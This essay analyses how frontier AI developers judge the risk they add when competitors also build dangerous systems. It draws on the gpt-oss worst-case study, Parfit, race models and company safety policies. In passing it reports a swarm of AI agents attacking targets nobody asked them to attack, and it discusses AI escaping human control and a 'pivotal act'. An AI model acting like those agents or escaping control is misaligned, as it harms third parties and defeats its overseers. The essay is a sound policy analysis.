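In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its most capable open model at the time. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked before the release whether attackers could retrain the model to reach "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

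The second question uses a post-AI baseline. The first also has a baseline, though an unstated one. OpenAI defines High capability in biology as giving novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" towards making known biological threats, and "counterfactual" means compared with what would otherwise happen.

To answer both questions, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, retrained the model as an attacker might. They rewarded it for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused, then trained it on biology problems while letting it use a web browser. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. They compared the retrained model with three open models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), with OpenAI's closed model o3, and where possible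 with human experts.

| Baseline | How the retrained model did in biology |
|---|---|
| Human experts | Better at one set of written questions, far worse at finding errors in laboratory protocols |
| o3 | One point ahead on one of OpenAI's four tests and behind on the others; about equal on outside tests |
| Existing open models | Generally the most capable; 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with browsing on outside tests |

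Wallace and colleagues also compared the original gpt-oss, without retraining or browsing, with the other open models. On most tests, at least one of those models already scored as well or nearly as well. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model fell short of High. The researchers judged that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological risk without significantly advancing the frontier, and OpenAI released it.

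In cybersecurity, the baseline hardly mattered, because every model scored zero on the simulated network attacks unless the researchers gave it hints.

The study is unusually thorough and open about its weaknesses. The researchers retrained only their own model, gpt-oss, so comparing it with other open models probably exaggerates its lead. Comparing the original gpt-oss with unmodified rivals avoids that problem but doesn't test the worst case. The set of "existing models" also grew during the study, as Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late to be included in the outside tests.

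The comparison with o3 is harder to interpret. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse biology questions, to represent an attacker who gets past its safeguards. But OpenAI can monitor o3 and cut off anyone who misuses it, and it can't do either with gpt-oss, so equal scores don't imply equal risk. Wallace and colleagues say that developers should consider absolute risk too, since a series of small increases could eventually reach a dangerous level.

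### When several developers could cause the same disaster

A terrorist attack can happen without AI, but an AI system can't escape human control in a world that has no such systems. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no "baseline" in the usual sense. Compared with a world without modern AI, the AI system with a 1% chance of causing extinction adds about one percentage point to the risk of extinction.

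Against a world that already contains dangerous AI, the answer depends on how the risks overlap. Let b be the chance that somebody else's system causes the catastrophe. If the risks are independent, a new system with risk p makes a difference only when all the others turn out safe, so

added risk = p × (1 − b)

If a rival already runs a system with a 1% risk, the 1% system adds 0.99 points. The rival's carelessness excuses almost nothing.

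When competitors' risk is high, a developer that counts only the risk it adds can justify very dangerous work. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that all three avoid it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so the total risk is 99.2%. If one developer stops, the risk is still 96%, so each can truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points.

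| Three developers, each with a risk of | Total risk if independent | Fall if one stops | Total risk if all share one flaw | Fall if one stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.97% | 0.98 points | 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 27.1% | 8.1 points | 10% | 0 |
| 80% | 99.2% | 3.2 points | 80% | 0 |

A regulator who let each developer add at most five percentage points to the total risk would therefore approve three developers that each posed an 80% risk and reject three that each posed a 10% risk. Under this rule, a developer can pass because its competitors are as reckless as it is.

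The last two columns cover the case in which the danger comes from something the systems share. If all three companies use the same training method, and the only doubt is whether that method is safe, their systems will all fail or all work, so stopping one doesn't change the risk. This matters more for the 1% system than independent overlap does, because three developers could each report an added risk of zero while humanity faced a 1% chance of extinction. Real systems probably fall between the two cases, because developers use similar technology but make their own mistakes.

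*marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post, argues against the whole practice of excusing a risk because others already pose similar ones. It describes a laboratory whose poor security creates a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The laboratory then learns of another that is just as careless, which doesn't make its own conduct acceptable. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the laboratory's marginal risk is also unacceptable: it raises the monthly chance of a pandemic from 1% to 1.99%. Marginal risk becomes a good excuse only when the total risk is already very high or the risks have shared causes.

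One reader of the post described a case where each of three developers has an 80% chance of building superintelligence, and the first to build it has a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of doom is about 89% with three developers, 86% with two and 72% with one. The first developer to enter the race adds most of the danger, but none of the three has to regard itself as that developer. The reader also pointed out that the calculation ignores the possibility that the developers might all agree to stop.

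### Individual effects and joint effects

Philosophers call a harm overdetermined if it would still have happened had any one contributor acted differently. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the example of two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither shooter made him worse off. Parfit argues that they still acted wrongly, because an act can be wrong if it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it causes none by itself.

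Parfit limits the set to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The victim would also have lived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had acted differently, but the group excludes Astaire because a change by the gunmen alone would have been enough. If three AI developers' systems share a fatal flaw, the group is those three companies and excludes a fourth whose system is safe.

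Parfit rejects equal division as a guide to action. This method would split the total evenly, making each of the three developers at 80% responsible for 33 points. Suppose a hundred trapped miners need four rescuers, and four people are already on their way. A fifth could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten people who will otherwise die. Equal division favours joining, because it credits the fifth rescuer with twenty lives, but joining saves no additional miners and the ten people die. Parfit thinks the fifth rescuer should choose whichever act leaves the most people alive.

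Other mistakes on Parfit's list concern effects that seem too small to matter. Parfit adapts a case from Jonathan Glover, a philosopher who had examined the excuse that "it makes no difference whether or not I do it". A thousand people each have a pint of water, and a thousand wounded men are thirsty in the desert. If everyone pours their pint into a cart for the men to share, each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he may not notice. Anyone who ignores such tiny benefits must conclude that nobody has a reason to contribute, even though the contributions together give every man a pint.

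Tiny chances also add up. Parfit imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any one-in-a-million risk, in reactors with many components that could each fail on any day. There would soon be a disaster. For the developers at 80%, the risk isn't even tiny, since 3.2 percentage points of extinction risk for eight billion people comes to 256 million expected deaths. We need Parfit's more controversial claim about groups only when a developer adds no risk at all.

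Parfit later withdrew that claim. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he distinguishes what would be right given all the facts from what is right given what a person has reason to believe. Given all the facts, the gunmen act wrongly together, although neither does individually. But if neither knew about the other, each expected to kill someone, which is enough to make each blameworthy.

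AI developers are in a harder position than those gunmen, because they know about one another. Parfit's advice for people in that position is that each should stop if stopping alone does no harm and there is even a slight chance that enough others will stop too. If stopping alone achieves nothing and makes matters slightly worse, the group has to find a way to coordinate. Which case applies to AI depends partly on whether a rival would build the same system anyway.

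*Overdetermination and Obligation* instead argues that people's intentions determine whether they act wrongly in such cases. This works well for gunmen, but no AI company intends to cause extinction, so this test might imply that none of the three developers acts wrongly. Petersson observes in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that Parfit's case for looking beyond single acts rests mainly on intuitions about overdetermined harms. People who don't share those intuitions have less reason to accept it.

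Some courts already hold people responsible for joint effects. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who developed a fatal cancer after being employed at five asbestos mines, each run by a different company. Exposure at any two of the mines would have been enough to cause the cancer. Each company could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway because of the other four. In some jurisdictions, all five would still be liable.

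Parfit's draft offers a better guide to choosing a baseline than either the individual or the joint view alone. Parfit writes that when I ask what I should do, what you do is part of the circumstances, but when I ask what we should do, it isn't. A company that controls only its own systems can reasonably compare its launch with a world where it alone stops, if it is honest about its rivals and has tried to reach an agreement with them. A government that can stop two of the three developers, each with an 80% risk of causing catastrophe, should count the 19.2 percentage points of risk that those two add together. For governments that could jointly stop all three, the figure is 99.2 points. If they licensed each developer separately because it added only 3.2 points, they would have approved an almost certain catastrophe.

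## The argument that a less safe competitor would build it anyway

When a company compares launching its AI with stopping alone, the alternative usually includes a competitor that keeps building. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that not building advanced AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2026), describes a broader version of this argument as the usual excuse of AI companies' leaders, who say that they can't stop the race but can race more safely than their competitors.

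Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. If a careful developer holds back, a rival will probably deploy a comparable system.
2. The rival's system is more likely to cause a catastrophe.
3. If the careful developer goes ahead, the rival becomes less likely to deploy, or its system does less harm.
4. The careful developer's entry doesn't speed up the race.

### How much displacement the argument needs

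Let a be the probability that the careful developer's system causes a catastrophe, and b the probability that the rival's system does if the rival deploys it. The rival deploys with probability q if the careful developer holds back and q′ if it goes ahead. Holding back leaves a total risk of qb. If the careful developer goes ahead, and the two systems fail independently, the total risk is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − q′b). Going ahead lowers the total only if

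a < (q − q′)b/(1 − q′b)

The displacement, q − q′, is the amount by which one launch lowers the chance of the other. When the risks are small, the limit on a is roughly the displacement times b.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that the careful developer's system has a 1% risk of catastrophe, the rival's has a 5% risk, and the rival has a 90% chance of deploying if the careful developer holds back. Holding back would leave a total risk of 4.5%.

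| Chance that the rival still deploys (q′) | Displacement | Total risk if the careful developer goes ahead | Limit on a | Does the 1% system pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 points | 1.50% | 4.0% | Yes |
| 50% | 40 points | 3.48% | 2.1% | Yes |
| 70% | 20 points | 4.47% | 1.04% | Barely |
| 80% | 10 points | 4.96% | 0.52% | No |
| 90% | None | 5.46% | 0 | No |
| 100% | −10 points | 5.95% | None | No |

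The 1% system passes only if launching it cuts the rival's chance of deploying by more than about 19 percentage points. If launching changes neither that chance nor b, the limit is zero however dangerous the rival's system is, because the careful developer has only added a second risk. If launching lowers that chance only a little, the rival's system must be much more dangerous for the 1% system to pass. When q′ is 80%, for example, it has to be more than nine times as dangerous.

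The test would be easier to pass if the two systems shared flaws, so that anything that made the 1% system fail would also make the rival's fail. Launching the 1% system would then add no risk in cases where the rival also deployed, and a displacement of 2.5 points would be enough. Some displacement would still be necessary, because launching would add risk in cases where the rival would not have deployed.

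### Would the rival go ahead, and could anyone stop it?

For American companies, the rival is often China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it into doing so. If they are right, q depends partly on what American developers do.

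American rivals may be open to persuasion too. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably after Amodei proposed in September 2026 that developers slow down together. Those responses don't commit either of them to anything, so they're weak evidence of what either would do. In an interview with Wiblin, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, said that many of those involved want to race. He rejects the idea that everyone wishes they could slow down but feels forced to race.

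That supports a high q, but it makes displacement harder to believe. A rival determined to deploy regardless of what others do is unlikely to give up because a safer system came out first. A hesitant rival is easier to displace, but it might also have agreed to hold back. The argument works best for a rival that is keen to deploy but would stop if someone beat it to the market, and it's not obvious that any frontier developer fits this description. Karpf judged in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race, yet OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are all still competing.

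A leading company could also displace a rival by supporting a law that stops both of them, or by paying the rival to leave. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a model by Stafford and Trager in which a leader that is far enough ahead has an incentive to share some technology with a laggard in exchange for the laggard leaving the race. The most drastic option is to use the new AI system to prevent anyone else from building one.

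The claim that the rival is more dangerous also needs evidence, and the developer making the argument is badly placed to judge. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The attacks may suggest that OpenAI is the more dangerous company, but Amodei warns against treating them as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

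Zarkesh (2026) wrote *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* about three months after leaving Anthropic. He writes that a large part of the company's case for pushing the frontier is that it doesn't trust others to lead, which gives it an incentive to keep thinking badly of them. The more charitably its staff see OpenAI, he argues, the harder it becomes to justify their own work on safety grounds.

### How an extra competitor changes the race

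The formula so far treats b as fixed, but a competitor may take more risks when it has a rival to beat. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI is safe equals the winner's safety level, and if it is not safe, it causes a disaster.

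How far teams cut corners depends partly on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. It ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster. The table applies their formulas to a case where capability also ranges from 0 to 1. In this case, the weakest team can match the strongest by dropping every precaution while the strongest keeps all of its own.

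| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

These percentages are the chance of disaster, and they are useful for comparisons, not as forecasts. A team with no competitors would have no reason to cut safety, so the second team to enter adds the most risk. When no team knows its own or any other team's capability and enmity is 1, a fifth team raises the risk only from 75% to 80%. So a company joining a crowded race can more plausibly claim to make little difference than one that enters second.

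Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. The competitor argument includes the belief that a rival's victory would be terrible, and in this model that belief also makes teams reckless. For two teams that know nothing about capabilities, increasing enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk from zero to 50%.

More teams can also make the race safer in one special case, when capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and a weak team rarely wins against many competitors.

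In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Later models are more favourable to openness. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* summarises work in which revealing capabilities publicly lowers the risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also considers sharing research findings. If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and in the model they would all slow to the pace they would choose together. Real labs publish late and keep some findings secret, so they would slow down less.

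Gan also models what happens when one developer holds back. Gan keeps the 18-month period and the 75% chance of catastrophe from the earlier model of pauses, but now has three labs racing. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months to complete the same stage, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. Gan chose the strength of competition to make racing take 18 months, so only the slower pace is a result of the model. If a single lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals also slow down, but only part of the way. Holding back alone therefore achieves much less than a common rule but more than nothing, and this partial benefit is missing from the competitor argument.

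In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, without knowing when the game would end. Those who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. A careful developer that takes the lead leaves its competitors behind, which might make them develop less safely. But the result may not apply to real companies, because players in a short game have much less to lose than the head of a company whose product could kill people.

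The argument can fail if launching first makes the rival launch even modestly sooner. Suppose launching the 1% system lowers the rival's chance of deploying from 90% to 60%. If the rival's risk stays at 5%, total risk falls from 4.5% to 4.0%. But if the competition also makes the rival launch two years earlier, and safety research would have cut its risk by about 10% in each of those years, the rival's risk is 6.1%. Total risk is then 4.6%, slightly higher than if the 1% system had not been launched.

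### What a company can do from the front

A careful developer can also try to make its rivals' systems safer. Even if deploying the system with a 1% risk doesn't change how likely the rival is to deploy, that system still passes if its developer can cut the rival's risk by roughly a fifth, from 5% to about 3.9%.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic was founded on the idea that its existence could lower the overall risk from AI. He describes how this works in hiring. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Rivals can also adopt published safety techniques, and carefully built AI may be among the best defences against AI built carelessly.

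Zarkesh now doubts that the world is better off for having Anthropic, but credits it with setting precedents on safety and transparency, doing useful research and working on regulation. The company also delayed a major training run and moved many researchers to safety work. Another critic, CA23 (2026), accepts in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' practices.

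No one knows whether these benefits amount to a fifth of the rival's risk. Gan's model gives some idea of how much a large change in norms could help. If every racing lab devoted 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. This would cut the risk by more than a quarter, but every lab would have to increase its safety share fivefold. The common rule on speed would lower the chance much further, to about 4%.

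Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field, though it also gives a company more power to raise other companies' standards. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has accelerated the race significantly by pushing the frontier itself, increasing the pressure on OpenAI and Google to automate AI research, and helping Chinese developers, who trained their models on the outputs of Anthropic's. His account is informed, but it is one person's testimony. Nobody can rerun the past few years without Anthropic to check whether he or Amodei is right.

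A leader could also use its lead to pause and make its system safer. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month for this. Even at the fastest rate of safety progress in Bostrom's scenario, 70% a year, a month's work would remove less than a tenth of the risk.

Some of the benefits may not require another frontier developer. Amodei argues that current models are much more useful for safety research than earlier ones were, which gives safety researchers a good reason to want access to them. But he also wants developers to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and researchers with that access could study frontier systems without building a competing one.

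### When every developer makes the same argument

Suppose three developers each have a system with a 5% risk of catastrophe. Each believes that its own system's risk is 1%, that each of the others' is 5%, and that the others will probably launch. Each also expects its own launch to displace the others. If all three launch and the risks are independent, the total risk is 14.3%, compared with zero if none had launched.

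All three developers could be honest. Each has made an ordinary mistake about how careful it is, and another about whether it would displace the others, since three developers can't all displace one another. Each is right that the others will go ahead, but only because the others believe the same of it. If each would prefer to hold back when the others do, an agreement they can check would remove the reason to launch.

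Karnofsky thinks many developers want to race, and an agreement among those who don't would do little to stop one who does. It would still reduce the number of systems that could cause a catastrophe and leave governments with fewer companies to restrain.

### A 50% chance of killing a billion people

The most extreme version of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he wrote that he would accept a powerful AI system with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

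The remark applies only to a system that carries out what he calls a pivotal act, which stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is destroying all the GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI, though he said he didn't advocate this. In the formula, a pivotal act reduces q′ to zero, so the limit on a becomes qb.

Yudkowsky thought both q and b were close to 100%. He expected five other developers to gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the first, and he thought existing techniques would almost certainly fail to stop such systems from killing everyone. If q is 100% and b is 99%, the limit is 99%, and a system with a 50% risk is within it. Someone who shares Scott Alexander's estimate of a 20% chance of doom would get a limit of 20%, which the same system would exceed.

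If the rival's system is almost certain to cause catastrophe, the careful developer also barely needs to displace the rival to justify a large risk. With b at 99%, lowering the rival's chance of deploying from 100% to 99% would be enough to justify a risk of just under 50%. Humanity's chance of surviving the rival would roughly double, from 1% to 2%, so the careful developer could halve that chance and still break even. This argument doesn't support the 50% figure unless catastrophe from the rival is nearly certain.

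Yudkowsky used the 50% figure to show how little he would ask for, and to argue that developers weren't on course to achieve even that. He didn't offer it as a target, because he thought that anyone who could get the risk that far below certainty could probably get it below 5% with slightly more effort.

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), call for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI has published a draft treaty to go with the book. Their call for a halt is consistent with the 2022 remark, because the title implies that a careful developer's system would be no safer. If a and b are both 99% and the rival has a 90% chance of deploying, holding back leaves a risk of 89%. Going ahead raises the risk to at least 99%, even if doing so stops the rival from deploying.

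A review in Lawfare calls the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven. The thesis depends on how hard it is to make AI share human goals, whether an AI that didn't share them could overthrow humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system is built. If any of these turns out better than they expect, the difference between a careful developer and a careless one could matter a great deal.

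### Refusing whatever others do

Some people reject the argument even when building the AI would lower the total risk. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a laboratory offering George, an unemployed chemist, a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more enthusiastically. Williams objected that judging the choice only by its outcome ignores George's special responsibility for his own actions.

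Someone who takes this view can hold that no company may expose eight billion people to a 1% risk of death without their agreement, even if a rival is about to expose them to a 5% risk. But in the example where q′ is 10%, holding back leaves the total risk three percentage points higher, which means 240 million more expected deaths. A strict objector would answer that the rival is responsible for those deaths.

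The strongest reply seems to be that the same people face both risks. In that example, going ahead lowers everyone's chance of dying from about 4.5% to 1.5%, so each person has a selfish reason to agree. Nobody sacrifices one group for another, as a doctor would by killing one patient to save five. But the developer hasn't asked them, it estimated all four probabilities itself, and it stands to make billions of dollars by going ahead. An independent estimate, especially of displacement, would make the appeal to everyone's interests much more convincing.

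The formula also lets the most reckless developer set the standard for everybody else. If the rival's risk were 50% instead of 5%, and displacement were still 80 points, the careful developer's limit would be 42%. Someone who thinks people have a right not to face such risks will find it strange that a third party's recklessness could weaken that right so much.

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announces a similar statement. Its signatories object that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet races to build it first. Soares says he has no confident answer about whether it is moral to build such a technology because you would do it more safely than the competition. But he thinks anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to do everything in their power to change the circumstances.

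A company that goes ahead only because its rivals would should want an enforceable limit that stops all of them, including itself, even if it would lose its lead. Outsiders can therefore test a developer's sincerity by checking whether it supports such a limit. Amodei's proposal for common limits on the pace of AI is a step toward one. Zarkesh worries that when a specific limit is proposed, Anthropic will find reasonable-sounding objections to it, and won't be able to tell whether they come from concern about safety or from the wish to stay ahead.

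## What company policies and regulators say about competitors' risk

Since 2023, AI companies have been writing exceptions into their safety policies that apply when competitors are less careful. Of the thirteen organisations that had published safety policies by October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six took competitors' models into account: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. None of the clauses they quote gives a probability, so whether the clauses would permit the AI system with a 1% chance of causing extinction depends on how one reads words such as "small" and "meaningfully".

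### From an emergency exit to a footnote

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy in 2023 with Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic. A company with such a policy names the safeguards it needs before its models reach certain levels of ability. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) quotes an escape clause that METR suggested for cases where reckless companies keep going while cautious ones slow down. Under the clause, a company could continue developing its models if it thought the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and had exhausted every other way of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

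Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a narrower exception. Anthropic (2023) promised to pause whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. It could loosen this promise only in consultation with governments and in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it.

Under a footnote in the same policy, Anthropic could not use competitors' models as a baseline. It could relax its safeguards if dangerous information became easier to find, but not if another company's language model was the reason.

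According to Williams and colleagues, Anthropic introduced a much broader exception in October 2024. A footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included it. If another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because the risk it added would be "small". It would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to act. The exception no longer required an emergency or prior consultation with governments.

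A company that calls its added risk "small" is assuming what it would need to show. The claim is plausible for weapons, since a terrorist who can already get help from one model may gain little from a second. It is much less plausible for loss of control. If a rival's system has a 5% chance of causing extinction, the company's own system has a 1% chance, and the risks are independent, the company's system adds 0.95 percentage points to the total risk.

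### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever others did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests couldn't show clearly whether a model was dangerous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. On the third point, RAND researchers had judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

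Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes how the first problem affected decisions. In May 2025, Anthropic added protections against misuse of its models for biological and chemical weapons, because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused while the risk was this uncertain would have little evidence to show others, and Karnofsky thinks it would look alarmist and encourage its rivals.

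Karnofsky also thinks the old promise distorted Anthropic's judgment of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced a pause or slowdown, so there was enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he felt the pressure.

Karnofsky predicted that no frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Seven months later, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. An eleven-day stop is too short to refute his prediction, but it shows that a leading company will sometimes stop without waiting for the others.

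In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, who also co-wrote the GovAI survey, point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if competitors were careless. Under the new policy, it begins with weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also think a pause would have been a credible warning to the rest of the world, and that a document in which Anthropic admits to high risk while defending deployment won't get the same reaction. But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that wouldn't be kept. If Anthropic had kept the promise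 and relied on the footnote, it would have had an incentive to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't.

I find this mostly convincing, but I share one reservation with Williams and Freund. If the problem is that stopping alone would hurt any company too much, Anthropic has a strong reason to campaign for rules that stop everyone, and they think its efforts fall short of what its own argument requires. One reader of Karnofsky's post more bluntly accused him of shirking responsibility for regulation.

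### What Anthropic has to do now

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) appears to be 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. It requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, the report must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. If a model poses a significant absolute risk, Anthropic must say so, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' systems. If Anthropic were one of the three developers in the earlier example, each with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, it couldn't report only the 3.2 percentage points that it added.

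More rules apply if Anthropic concludes that AI poses a high risk across the industry and defends going ahead partly on the grounds that its own contribution is limited. It then has to explain

- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits come from keeping its models in use or developing better ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

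Normally, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company. If the argument about added risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

These rules make the competitor argument public and give more people a chance to reject it, but they don't limit how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic could publish a report estimating a 1% or 10% chance of extinction and still go ahead if the board and the trust agreed. In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that in his opinion Anthropic had not yet gone ahead with a high-risk system, which suggests that it had not needed the argument by then.

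An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations involving competitors. In the first two, a "highly capable" model is one that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one whose contribution to AI research has doubled the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead with a highly capable model | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
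| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

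The table has no row for a close race in which some competitors are careless or secretive, and Anthropic does not promise to delay in that situation. Companies are most likely to say then that a less safe rival would build the system anyway. Both of Anthropic's promises to delay also depend on good evidence about competitors, so Anthropic is less bound to delay when it knows less about them.

Karnofsky defends this by saying that it is very hard to know what safeguards competitors have, or even how capable their unreleased models are. He argues that a promise to pause whenever that evidence was missing might force Anthropic into a costly pause that nobody thought was a good idea. He expects the appendix to do little good or harm as written. Anthropic clarified in an April 2026 update that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, which was already the case.

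### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI had no exception for competitors in its first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, and OpenAI added one in April 2025. It applies when another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements on four conditions, which Williams and colleagues quote in full:

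1. OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.
4. It shares information to support that claim.

Under its policy, OpenAI keeps its safeguards as they are if it can't find out what a rival has done, whereas not knowing has the opposite effect in Anthropic's appendix.

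The first condition would probably rule out the 1% system, because an extra 0.95 percentage points of extinction risk is meaningful by any normal standard. The system could still pass if it shared a fatal flaw with the rival's system, since it would then add no risk. The third condition compares only safeguards, so a model with better safeguards than a rival's could meet it and still be more dangerous because it is more capable and has more users.

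It is unclear how long the clause will last. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after the Hugging Face breach, though OpenAI still used it to classify Astra in September. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considered the original framework obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously.

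The rules OpenAI announced in November cover the whole life of a model. Frontier models are trained without live internet access, and each needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about how much risk a system poses. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, said the company was working on a framework to turn such practices into formal rules. A safety case for the 1% system would have to justify the 1% risk, and a rival's carelessness would not make that easier. An exception based on competitors' risk could still let OpenAI deploy the system after the safety case had failed.

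### Other developers and the European Union

Google DeepMind's policy of February 2025 made some of its protections depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The company removed that line in September 2025, but Williams and colleagues found weaker versions of the idea in the new text. Under the new text, Google DeepMind may reduce security for a model whose capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. This makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little by stealing something available elsewhere, but it doesn't justify relaxing precautions against a model that might escape by itself.

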